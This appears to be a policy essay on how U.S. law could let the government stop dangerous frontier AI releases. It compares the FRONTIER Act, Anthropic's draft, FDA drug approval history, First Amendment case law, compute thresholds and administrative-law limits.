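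Under the draft, each developer would hire an outside evaluator registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department, which would take the evidence to the federal district court in Washington. A judge there would decide whether to halt the release. No other federal agency could order a developer to stop.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary can stop a model before any judge reviews the decision. Anthropic's proposal would have protected the company better in June, because Commerce would have had to convince a judge before shutting down Fable 5.

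The judge's role could also slow the government in an emergency. An evaluator would have 72 hours to report a danger, and Commerce would go to court only after receiving the report. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day when necessary, so most of the delay would come from the 72 hours and from preparing the evidence. Congress could shorten the delay by requiring an immediate report and letting officials stop a model for two or three days while they applied to the court.

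Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The draft is consistent with that statement if it counts as a strong law, but Bullock's comparison gives lawmakers some reason to question whether it does.

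On September 9, OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety requirements, citing concern that AI could speed up its own development, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. It backed a California law, signed the same day, on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. Neither step commits OpenAI to accepting a government veto, because a company can support required tests and audits and still want the final decision on a release.

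Google has committed to less. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the September accord, and Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, agreed with Anthropic's call for slower development. Neither the accord nor that call gives the government power to stop a release. Of the three companies, only Anthropic has proposed a specific procedure for the government to do so, and that procedure requires the government to persuade a judge first.

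### Whether the tests exist

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that the tests and metrics these reviews would need do not yet exist. The objection is partly right. Britain's AI Security Institute can already compare models on simulated network attacks, but nobody has established the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

Without the necessary tests, officials who had to approve every model would have no good basis for saying yes. Many would refuse or ask for more time out of caution, which would hold back safe models. Under a waiting period, officials would have no good basis for objecting, so most models, including dangerous ones, would go ahead when the time ran out.

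An emergency stop depends less on good tests, because officials can rely on evidence about a specific danger, such as a successful attack. But they may get that evidence only after the release. A waiting period could help produce better tests by giving testers regular access to new models. Congress could begin with compulsory access and a short wait, and let the agency block releases only for risks for which it has published a test and a threshold. Cyberattacks would probably qualify first, while the risk of losing control of a model might take much longer.

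### The First Amendment objection

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it reaches anyone. American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to almost any other limit on speech. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would harm national security.

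Opponents of pre-release approval argue that it is a prior restraint. They point out that models produce words, and that the public has a right to receive information as well as to give it. Courts have also treated computer code as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court in California ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get an export licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. Opponents argue that if code is speech, requiring official approval before anyone can use a model is censorship.

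The usual reply is that a model's weights are functional. They are billions of numbers that a computer uses in its calculations, and hardly anyone publishes them to express an idea. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court agreed that code can be speech but allowed the restriction because it targeted what the program did. A review of whether a model can break into computer networks likewise targets what the model does, regardless of the opinions it expresses.

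Neither case settles the matter. The *Bernstein* court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so the ruling never became binding. *Corley* concerned a program with one main function, whereas people also use a frontier model to explain history and draft political speeches. An order against the whole model would block these uses along with the dangerous ones, so the reply is more convincing for a restriction on helping with cyberattacks than for a ban on the entire model. The reply is also imperfect for weights, because researchers study and publish them to share their work, much as Bernstein wanted to do with his code.

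If courts treated a model as speech, an approval rule with no deadline would fail under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a state system for approving films. It held that a censor must either issue a licence or go to court within a short, fixed time, that the court must decide quickly, and that the censor must prove its case. Anthropic's draft comes close to this procedure because the government has to go to a judge.

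It is harder to say whether a court would uphold a 45-day wait. In 1971, the Supreme Court read a customs law on obscene imports as giving officials 14 days to start a court case. But a serious test of a frontier model may take weeks, far longer than the afternoon an inspector needs to look through a book. A judge might accept the longer wait if the developer could then release the model without further approval.

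If courts instead decided that the review was unrelated to what a model expresses, the government would have more freedom. The Supreme Court ruled in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for events in city parks, that this kind of review does not need all the *Freedman* safeguards. It still needs standards clear enough to guide officials and let a court review their decisions. A law that let officials reject a model as "unsafe" without a published test or threshold could fail even under this more lenient rule.

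## Drug approval and the measured cost of delay

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new drugs Americans may buy, under an approval law that has remained in force through every change of president since 1962. Economists have therefore had time to estimate the harm from the FDA's delays and study whether faster decisions made drugs less safe. Some of the FDA's methods would suit AI models, but models differ from drugs in ways that make these estimates hard to apply to AI.

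### From a waiting period to approval

Under a 1938 law, a company that wanted to sell a new drug had to send the FDA evidence that the drug was safe. The agency had at most 180 days to refuse, and if it did not, the company could start selling. Some senators want a similar waiting period of 45 days for AI models.

In 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on companies that sold doubtful drugs at high prices. His proposals might have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the existing law, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use.

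Congress amended the law in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA could order changes to their clinical trials or stop them. Congress also replaced the waiting period, which had been limited to 180 days, with a requirement that companies wait for the agency's approval, however long it took.

The number of new drugs then fell sharply. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted drugs with a chemical formula that nobody had sold before. An average of 41.5 a year reached the market from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, he built a statistical model using data from 1948 to 1962 on the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of existing drugs. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed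 the whole decline to the law. A comparison with Britain supported his conclusion, since the United States introduced 13 percent more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 but only about half as many in 1966–71.

Patients would have lost nothing if the missing drugs didn't work. Peltzman reasoned that before 1962, doctors and patients would have abandoned useless drugs after trying them. But drugs launched in 1960–62 had the same average market share four years after launch as after one year, so he concluded that most of them worked.

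He estimated that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs they never got, and about $50 million more because older drugs faced less competition. On pessimistic assumptions, patients saved $139 million by avoiding ineffective drugs, or $56 million after he allowed for patients who would have given those drugs up anyway. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year.

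The prediction of 41 drugs a year rests on only fifteen yearly observations, and the thalidomide scandal could have made companies more cautious even without a new law. Sales are also a poor test of whether a drug works, because many patients recover anyway and credit the drug. Peltzman checked his result against reviews by the American Medical Association. By his deliberately harsh count, 20 percent of the reviewed drugs from 1960–62 were unproven, ineffective or no better than something cheaper, compared with about 10 percent of those from 1964–70. He thought the difference might be due to chance, but a successful law would also produce it. The study leaves out drug safety, which he covered separately.

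Most bills on AI releases would avoid this cost because they would not require developers to prove that their models are useful. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that regulators should check usefulness too, since otherwise they have to take a product's benefits on trust when weighing them against its risks. The FRONTIER Act would create that problem because its safety test compares a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risk.

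### Fees in exchange for deadlines

By the late 1980s, FDA reviews often took more than two years, and AIDS patients were protesting that people died while they waited. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for reviewing their applications and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA committed to deciding most applications by a deadline, now generally ten months for an ordinary drug and six for a priority one. If the agency misses a deadline, the drug still stays off the market. The fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them, and the next renewal is due by the end of September 2027.

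Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated the value of the faster reviews. They used drug sales to measure the value of earlier access and looked at which drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons. They estimated that drug companies gained $7 billion to $11 billion and patients gained $7 billion to $20 billion. They equated the combined gain with 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and estimated that unsafe drugs caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life.

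The study calculated the years of life gained by converting money into years at about $100,000 each, not by counting patients who lived longer. The money included the companies' profits. The patients' share alone comes to between 70,000 and 200,000 years, which is still more than 56,000, but the margin is small at the low end. A related paper, *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007), put the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The top of that range exceeds the later study's lowest estimate of the gain, $14 billion.

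### Whether the deadlines made drugs less safe

The estimate of 56,000 lost years relied on reports of drug harm that people had sent to the FDA, and most such harm goes unreported. Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller, shows how much difference this can make. The FDA approved it in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, a safety researcher at the FDA, and his colleagues used patient records to estimate that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

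If 44 percent of the lower number died and each lost 16 years of life, Vioxx alone took about 620,000 years of life. That is eleven times the supposed maximum for all the withdrawn drugs and twice the highest estimate of the gain from faster reviews. An FDA official dismissed Graham's numbers as the product of a model built on assumptions. The agency might also have approved Vioxx without the 1992 law. But Philipson and colleagues called their figure an "extreme upper bound" because they attributed every withdrawal to the law, so the figure should include Vioxx.

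In 2008, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Reviewers short of time may approve a drug with questions still open. But difficult applications also take longer, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (January 2026) notes that drugs from the FDA's expedited programs more often face safety actions after approval, such as new warnings or withdrawal. Speed explains only part of the difference, because these programs are for serious diseases and often accept less evidence. Faster review probably helped patients in most cases, but one dangerous drug taken by millions of people could cancel out years of those benefits.

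### How much proof to ask for

Drug trials usually have to meet the same statistical standard whatever the disease. If a drug doesn't work, it should have no more than a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck. A stricter standard would keep out more useless drugs, but in a trial of the same size it would also reject more good ones.

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated which approval standard would do the least expected harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, the best standard would let through 23.9 to 27.8 percent of ineffective drugs. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it would let through only 1.2 to 1.5 percent. The FDA's usual standard was therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer. An earlier version with the same title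 (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) explains that the calculation also counts patients who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial, so a bigger trial is not always better.

An invented example shows the reasoning. One drug treats a fatal disease that has no other treatment, and the other treats a mild condition that existing drugs already control. Each has a 50 percent chance of working. Approving either drug if it doesn't work costs each patient four months of healthy life through side effects. Rejecting a drug that works costs each patient 20 months for the fatal disease but only one month for the mild condition. The FDA can apply a strict or a lenient standard to a trial of the same size:

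| | Strict standard | Lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an ineffective drug passes | 2.5% | 20% |
| Chance that an effective drug fails | 30% | 5% |
| Expected loss per patient, fatal disease | 3.05 months | 0.90 months |
| Expected loss per patient, mild condition | 0.20 months | 0.43 months |

The loss for the fatal disease under the strict standard is 0.5 × 2.5% × 4 months plus 0.5 × 30% × 20 months, or 3.05 months. The lenient standard is better for that disease because missing a good drug does so much harm. The strict one is better for the mild condition because patients have little to gain from another drug.

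The answer depends heavily on the assumed chance that the drug works. If it is 10 percent instead of 50, the expected loss for the fatal disease is 0.69 months under the strict standard and 0.82 under the lenient one, so the strict standard becomes the better choice for both drugs. A lenient standard might also lower that chance by encouraging companies to submit weaker drugs. Patients, companies and regulators may disagree about how bad each error is, but using the calculation requires them to state their assumptions.

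In 2020, when Covid-19 vaccines were urgently needed, the FDA still required large trials but authorized the first vaccines after about two months of follow-up. *Peltzman Revisited*, which applies the 1973 study's question to newer cases, finds that this accelerated approval had unprecedented net benefits.

An AI law could also vary the standard of proof with the need and the possible harm. Officials might accept limited evidence before hospital security teams preview a model, because the teams need it urgently and the developer can cut off their access the same day. They could ask for much stronger evidence before a developer publishes the weights.

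### What an AI law could borrow

A deal like the one Congress made in 1992 could ease CAISI's funding shortage. If developers submitted ten models a year and paid $2 million for each, the fees would bring in $20 million, more than CAISI's total funding for fiscal 2026. The $2 million fee would be a small expense for a company that spends billions on AI, and officials would have less excuse for a slow review.

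Fees might also make reviewers too eager to please the companies that pay them. The danger would be greater for an AI office than for the FDA, because a handful of developers would provide nearly all the money. Congress could reduce this danger by charging a fixed yearly fee that did not depend on the outcome or speed of a review.

An approval law also does not guarantee that the agency keeps its staff. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, a medical paper, reports that the FDA cut about 3,500 positions, more than one in six, in April 2025, and warns of slower reviews and weaker safety monitoring. An AI testing office with a few dozen specialists could become unable to meet a deadline after a much smaller cut.

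Conditional approval may also be useful for AI models. Under the FDA's accelerated approval program, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, if it then runs trials to confirm that patients do better. More than one in ten new drugs since 1992 have taken this route, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. A developer could similarly release a model to a limited group, then to everyone once it had shown that the model's safeguards worked in use.

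But follow-up studies often come late. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* gives the example of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug whose maker, Biogen, received nine years to finish its confirmatory trial. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024 without finishing the trial. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* questions how well the FDA can enforce such deadlines. Conditional access to an AI model would need to end automatically after a few weeks or months if the developer didn't produce the required evidence, since the model could be obsolete before officials withdrew permission.

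Monitoring after release could work better for hosted models than it does for drugs. The FDA depends on somebody noticing an injury, suspecting the drug and reporting it. An AI developer can search its own records for signs of misuse and block a technique for every user at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug can stay on the market for decades, and a ten-month review takes up less than 6 percent of its first 15 years. But a review of that length would last longer than many AI models stay competitive. At the recent pace, about six models in a row could take the lead in Epoch AI's capability index during one such review. Users would lose only the improvement over older models, which they could still use, whereas a patient waiting for the first treatment for a disease has no older treatment to use.

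The FDA also approves a drug for stated uses, which a trial can test, but a frontier model has no such list of uses. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell give the difficulty of defining the regulated product as one of several reasons why drug-style approval, applied without adaptation, would fit frontier AI poorly. Developers also keep changing their models after release, so the law would have to specify which changes need another review.

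Most of a drug's side effects fall on the patient, who can weigh them with a doctor, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model. A regulator therefore can't rely on users' consent or willingness to pay to judge whether the risk is worthwhile. Peltzman and Philipson's group inferred a drug's value from its sales, and that method would miss most of the harm that worries Congress.

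Americans can't easily buy a drug that the FDA has not approved, but they can switch to a Chinese model while an American one is under review. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body to test frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the United States. The rules would also cover foreign and open models, but TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that he did not explain how the body would make Chinese developers submit theirs.

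The main difference is that AI has no equivalent of a clinical trial. Researchers can give a drug to a randomly chosen half of a group of patients and compare the two halves. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, they can be about 95 percent confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. A model might cause a catastrophe in one conversation in ten million. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is lower than that would take about 30 million test conversations without a catastrophe, and they would have to resemble the ones real attackers will have. Attackers choose their requests to get around the safeguards, so a random sample of ordinary use would reveal little about them.

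Testers measure whether a model can do dangerous things, but officials still have to guess how often people will use it to do them. Carpenter and Ezell call this "Knightian uncertainty", meaning that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the danger. A calculation for AI models like the one Isakov and colleagues made for each disease would have to rely on guesses.

### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

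Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants companies to have to convince a regulator that an AI model is safe before releasing it. Shibu (2026), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, reported his proposal in October. According to IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese account of the same podcast interview, he said that getting a drug past the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work and that AI should face at least a similar requirement.

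Few companies could pay that much for each model, and those that could might welcome the protection from smaller rivals. The AI Now Institute, which also sees the FDA as a useful example, concedes that the agency's hurdles have reduced competition. An AI law could limit this effect by exempting smaller developers, as most of the current bills do.

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) contrasts drug companies, which must run clinical trials under FDA rules, with AI companies, which test their own products in private. Drug companies also run and pay for their own trials, but the FDA sets the rules in advance and examines the data. A regulator could do the same for AI without running every test itself.

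*US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic compares frontier models to airplanes and instead favors the Federal Aviation Administration as the example for regulation. The comparison fits in one respect, since a plane crash can kill people on the ground and an AI model can likewise harm people who don't use it. But AI inspectors lack the century of accidents that aircraft inspectors can use to decide what to test.

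Opponents fear that officials would refuse too often. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued in July that the White House might already have created an "FDA for AI" in effect, with standards that nobody knew. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, predicted in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* in June that the government, until it had a safety standard, would refuse every request to release a model. That prediction went too far, since officials let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 within two weeks. Ball accepts that the catastrophic risks are serious and objects mainly to the missing standard and the shortage of expert staff.

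Some supporters of approval also want groundwork done first. *Certified Safe* (2024) favours seriously considering approval for frontier models, but it sets out three urgent steps and four further ones to pursue before the government applies it. The FDA had done similar groundwork, having reviewed the safety of drugs for 24 years before Congress required proof that they worked.

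## What makes a release law last

Unlike the drug approval law, a release law for AI might not last. A later government could repeal or stop enforcing it, or its definitions could stop covering the dangerous models. Congress can protect a rule from a hostile administration by writing it into the statute, but that also makes the rule harder to update.

### The design choices side by side

The FRONTIER Act column describes the bill as its sponsors introduced it in July.

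| | June export-control order | Voluntary federal review | State frontier laws | FRONTIER Act | Drug approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export-control law, as Commerce read it | Executive order | State statutes | Federal statute, if enacted | Federal statute |
| Trigger | Two models named in a letter | Classified test of cyber capabilities | 10^26 operations, plus revenue for most duties | 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending for most duties | Any new drug |
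| Who decides on release | Commerce secretary | Developer, under pressure from officials | Developer | Developer, unless the commerce secretary issues an emergency order | FDA |
| Time limit | None | 30 days of early government access; none on the public's wait | No wait | No wait; emergency orders last 45 days, then 90 at a time | Six or ten months for most reviews, but a late decision doesn't free the drug |
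| Appeal | None in the letter | None | Developer can contest penalties in court | Federal court, after a final order | FDA hearing, then a federal appeals court |
| What the public sees | No official findings | The order, but not the framework | Safety frameworks and model reports | Frameworks, model reports and redacted final orders | Approvals and the reviews behind them |
| State law | Left in place | Left in place | Some federal rules can replace state ones | Blocks state duties in three areas | Courts settle conflicts |
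| How it changes | Another letter | New executive order or private agreement | Legislatures, and in New York also a regulator | Officials' rules, within limits set by Congress | FDA rules, within limits set by Congress |

Only drug approval always makes a company wait for official consent. Among the AI arrangements, only the FRONTIER Act would give a developer a set procedure for challenging a stop order in court.

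The drug law has remained usable partly because Congress wrote the duty to prove safety and effectiveness into the statute but let the FDA decide what counts as a good trial for each disease. Congress could divide the work similarly in a release law, but it would first have to define which models the law covers.

### How a compute threshold ages

President Biden's 2023 order used a threshold of 10^26 operations only until the Commerce Department could write a fuller definition, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) explains. President Trump revoked the order, but three state laws and the FRONTIER Act use the same threshold.

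Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed the threshold in 2023. xAI's Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its estimates showed only three in mid-2026, so the projection assumes rapid growth.

The threshold ages in two directions because computing gets cheaper and training gets more efficient. In this invented example, the operations needed to produce a dangerous skill halve each year, while the price of computing falls by 30 percent:

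| Year | Operations needed for the dangerous skill | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million |
| 2027 | 1 × 10^26 | $70 million |
| 2028 | 0.5 × 10^26 | $49 million |
| 2030 | 0.125 × 10^26 | $24 million |

By 2028, a developer could build a model with the skill using half the threshold and have no obligations to the government. By 2030, a company with $24 million could exceed the threshold and have to file reports on a model far behind the frontier.

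Distilling a small model from a stronger one can produce the gap immediately. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that part. Developers can also improve a model by letting it compute longer when it answers, which adds nothing to its training compute. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months, though it probably fell below the threshold.

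Training is also getting harder to define. If a developer uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations to train a model and another 0.3 × 10^26 to generate its practice problems, the law covers the model only if the operations for the practice problems count. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same question about failed training runs and models that keep learning after release. States could answer these questions differently, and developers would have reason to choose whichever method kept them under the threshold.

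Lawmakers who keep a compute threshold because compute is easy to estimate in advance can reduce its errors by adding a second test, but the effect depends on whether a model must meet either test or both. An early version of California's SB 1047 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations or were likely to perform as well as such a model from 2024, so it would have caught efficient models. The final version covered only models that both used that much compute and cost more than $100 million to train, which would have exempted cheaper models.

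A law could combine the two by exempting cheap models unless tests show that they are dangerous. The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, but the developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold and change the threshold itself. By contrast, officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them, which would help if the law covered too many companies, but not if a dangerous model fell below the thresholds.

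### Regulating the model or the company

A threshold based on tested capability should stay useful longer than one based on a count of operations. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a capability threshold gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one brings the company under the law. Congress could remove much of that incentive by requiring tests of every leading developer's models, but it would then need another way to identify the leading developers.

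Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, and his coauthor Ketan Ramakrishnan would use spending to decide whom the law covers. Their sample text covers anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. They compare this to financial regulation, where a bank's rules often depend on its size because its products change quickly. The list of companies that can spend $1 billion changes much more slowly than the list of leading models, and generalist lawmakers can follow it more easily.

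Regulating the company also covers dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, or one of its employees might sabotage its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is far below the compute threshold.

The proposal avoids much of the argument about when an altered model becomes a new one by having each covered company report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in any of its systems. Between those reports, the company would also report major decisions likely to greatly increase capability or substantially increase the risk of severe harm.

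Regulating by company size works well for reports and audits but less well for a waiting period. If a law imposed a 45-day wait, a company about to update its model would need to know whether the wait applied to the update. That can't be determined from the company's size, so the law would still need a test for the model.

A company could also split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such tricks would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

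The more serious objection is that small companies may become dangerous too. Open-weight models are already only months behind the frontier, and a firm that distilled one cheaply would fall below a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules might not be enough in that case, and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

The FRONTIER Act mixes the approaches but applies the compute threshold first. A company that spent $10 billion on AI would have no duties under it if each of its models stayed below 10^26 operations. ARI, the advocacy group, proposes a similar combination of 10^26 operations and $100 million in yearly training costs, but its regulator would review the compute figure on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a test of capabilities. A law would last longer if it used spending to decide who must accept audits and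 testing, and the test results to decide whether a particular release has to wait.

### What Congress can leave to officials

For forty years, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means.

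The case concerned a rule that made herring boat owners pay up to $710 a day for observers who collected data on their catch. Congress had said who would pay in some fisheries but not in this one. A release law that required outside testing without specifying who would pay could lead to a similar lawsuit.

Congress can authorize an official to define "frontier model" and revise the definition every year. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2024) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that when a statute validly delegates authority, "courts must respect the delegation". A court would check whether the official stayed within the limits Congress set, but would have less reason to choose its own definition. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies.

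The major-questions doctrine further limits agencies. Courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a new power of great economic or political importance. The Institute for Law & AI warns that even defining "frontier AI" could count as a major question in some settings.

The Court most recently considered the major-questions doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), when it struck down tariffs that the president had imposed under an emergency law. The law allowed him to "regulate" imports but did not mention tariffs. Six justices rejected his reading, but only three of them relied on the doctrine, and those three saw no exception for emergency laws. The other three reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. The law professor Ronald Levin argues in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026)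 that the doctrine may matter less than it seemed to.

Even if Levin is right, the case shows the risk of building a release policy on vague words in an old statute. An express power to suspend a model's release, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would be much more likely to survive a court challenge than a broad instruction to protect the public from AI.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes that Congress exempt model licensing from the usual public comment process and White House review of regulations, so that rules can keep up with AI. The exemption would also let the next administration weaken the rules just as fast, as happened with the AI Diffusion Rule. A narrower exemption could allow officials to add an urgent test immediately but require public comment before they removed one.

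### Congressional vetoes and independent boards

Congress might want to let officials stop a release but keep a veto over their decisions. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) limits how it can do that. The House had overridden a decision to let Jagdish Chadha, an immigrant facing deportation, stay in the country. The Supreme Court ruled that one chamber could not do this alone. To change people's legal rights, Congress has to pass a measure through both chambers and present it to the president.

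A release law therefore couldn't let a Senate committee cancel an emergency order. Both chambers could pass a resolution against the order, but the president could veto it. In 2019, Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency declaration on the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. Congress would have more control if each order expired after, say, six months unless a new law extended it. The order would then end if Congress did nothing, and the president would have no resolution to veto.

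Congress might instead give the decision to a board whose members the president could not easily fire. The Supreme Court largely ruled out that option on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission without claiming any misconduct, although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court ruled six to three for the president, holding that officials who exercise executive power, including by writing binding rules and enforcing them against companies, must be removable at will. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution's text and history let Congress limit the reasons for removal, according to Ballotpedia News.

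The same day, the Court voted five to four to protect the Federal Reserve's independence, a decision covered in DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that this decision was in "serious tension" with the ruling on the trade commission, according to Talking Points Memo. An AI board would have trouble claiming the same exception because the Court based it on history and the Federal Reserve's role in monetary policy.

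The ruling changes little for the FRONTIER Act, which gives the emergency power to a cabinet secretary whom the president can already dismiss. It matters more for a board like the one in Senator Warner's bills. If the board could block releases or fine developers, the president could probably replace any member who disagreed with him. Congress might still be able to protect members from dismissal if the board only tested models and published the results, since the Court did not decide how far Congress can protect officials who exercise no executive power.

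A federal judge would be more independent than any panel inside the executive branch in a hearing on an emergency order. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to grant the extension. The order would stay in effect while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period.

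### Fixed rules, delegated standards and expiry dates

A fixed rule in a statute is predictable, and a hostile official can't quietly weaken it. An official can update a delegated standard, but can also neglect it or write it to suit the companies it covers. Congress can limit the effects of neglect by supplying a default. Under the final version of SB 1047, a California agency was to set a new compute threshold by 2027, but the old number would have stayed in force if the agency did nothing.

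ARI tries to limit industry influence by barring the regulator from lowering safety standards it has already set. The regulator could add categories of risk, but only the legislature could remove one. These limits would keep a regulator friendly to industry from undoing the law, but they could also preserve a mistake. If a required test turned out to measure nothing useful, developers would argue for dropping it, and opponents would say that dropping it lowered the standard. Congress could let the regulator replace a test after publishing evidence that the new one protects people at least as well.

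An expiry date, or sunset clause, protects against old mistakes by making Congress vote again to keep the law. It also shifts the burden of winning that vote from the law's opponents to its supporters. To repeal a permanent law, opponents need majorities in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Supporters of an expiring law need all of these to renew it, while opponents only have to block the renewal.

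A popular program can expire without a majority in Congress opposing it. In July 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend federal security rules for plants that hold dangerous chemicals. A senator objected to a quick vote, the rules lapsed a few days later, and Congress had still not restored them a year afterwards.

ARI would let its whole plan expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the government would review each part beforehand. A law passed in 2027 would run until 2036, long enough to produce evidence about audits and incident reports. But nine years is too long to wait to correct a compute threshold, so the regulator would have to update it in the meantime.

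Drug law is another model. The FDA's authority to charge review fees expires every five years, but the approval requirement is permanent. Companies want the fees renewed because the fees fund faster reviews, so Congress gets a regular chance to revise the system without putting the approval requirement at risk. The companies also negotiate with the FDA over each renewal, which gives them regular influence over the agency. A release law could make the emergency power and the right to appeal permanent, but set an expiry date for testing fees or particular reporting duties.

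If the federal duties expired but the ban on state rules continued, nobody could require the reports. Congress could avoid this by ending the ban on each state rule on the same day as the federal duty that replaced it.

### Why some reforms survived

Passing a law with a large majority doesn't guarantee that later Congresses will keep it. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several American reforms after enactment. He found that they lasted when they changed the institutions and interests around them, making reversal difficult.

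Airline deregulation is his clearest example of success. Congress ended federal control of fares and routes in 1978 and closed the agency that had regulated them by 1985. Airlines reorganized their routes around large hub airports, new competitors entered, and soon hardly anyone had both the power and the desire to restore the old system. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 did less well. It lowered tax rates and removed many special tax breaks, but the committees that wrote tax breaks kept their power and the industries that wanted them kept lobbying. Within seven years Congress had raised rates twice, and it kept adding new breaks.

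Like tax reform, a release law would spread its benefits across millions of people and impose its costs on a few rich companies that follow Congress closely. Its main benefit would be preventing disasters, so the people it protected would never know it. The law would be more likely to last if it also gave those companies something they wanted to keep, such as a deadline for the government, a right to go to court, or one set of rules for the whole country. Licensed evaluators would also defend a law that brought them business.

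Evaluators who support the law may also defend tests that no longer work, and large developers may defend requirements that keep out smaller rivals. Congress could reduce this risk by letting officials change the tests and replace evaluators without amending the law.

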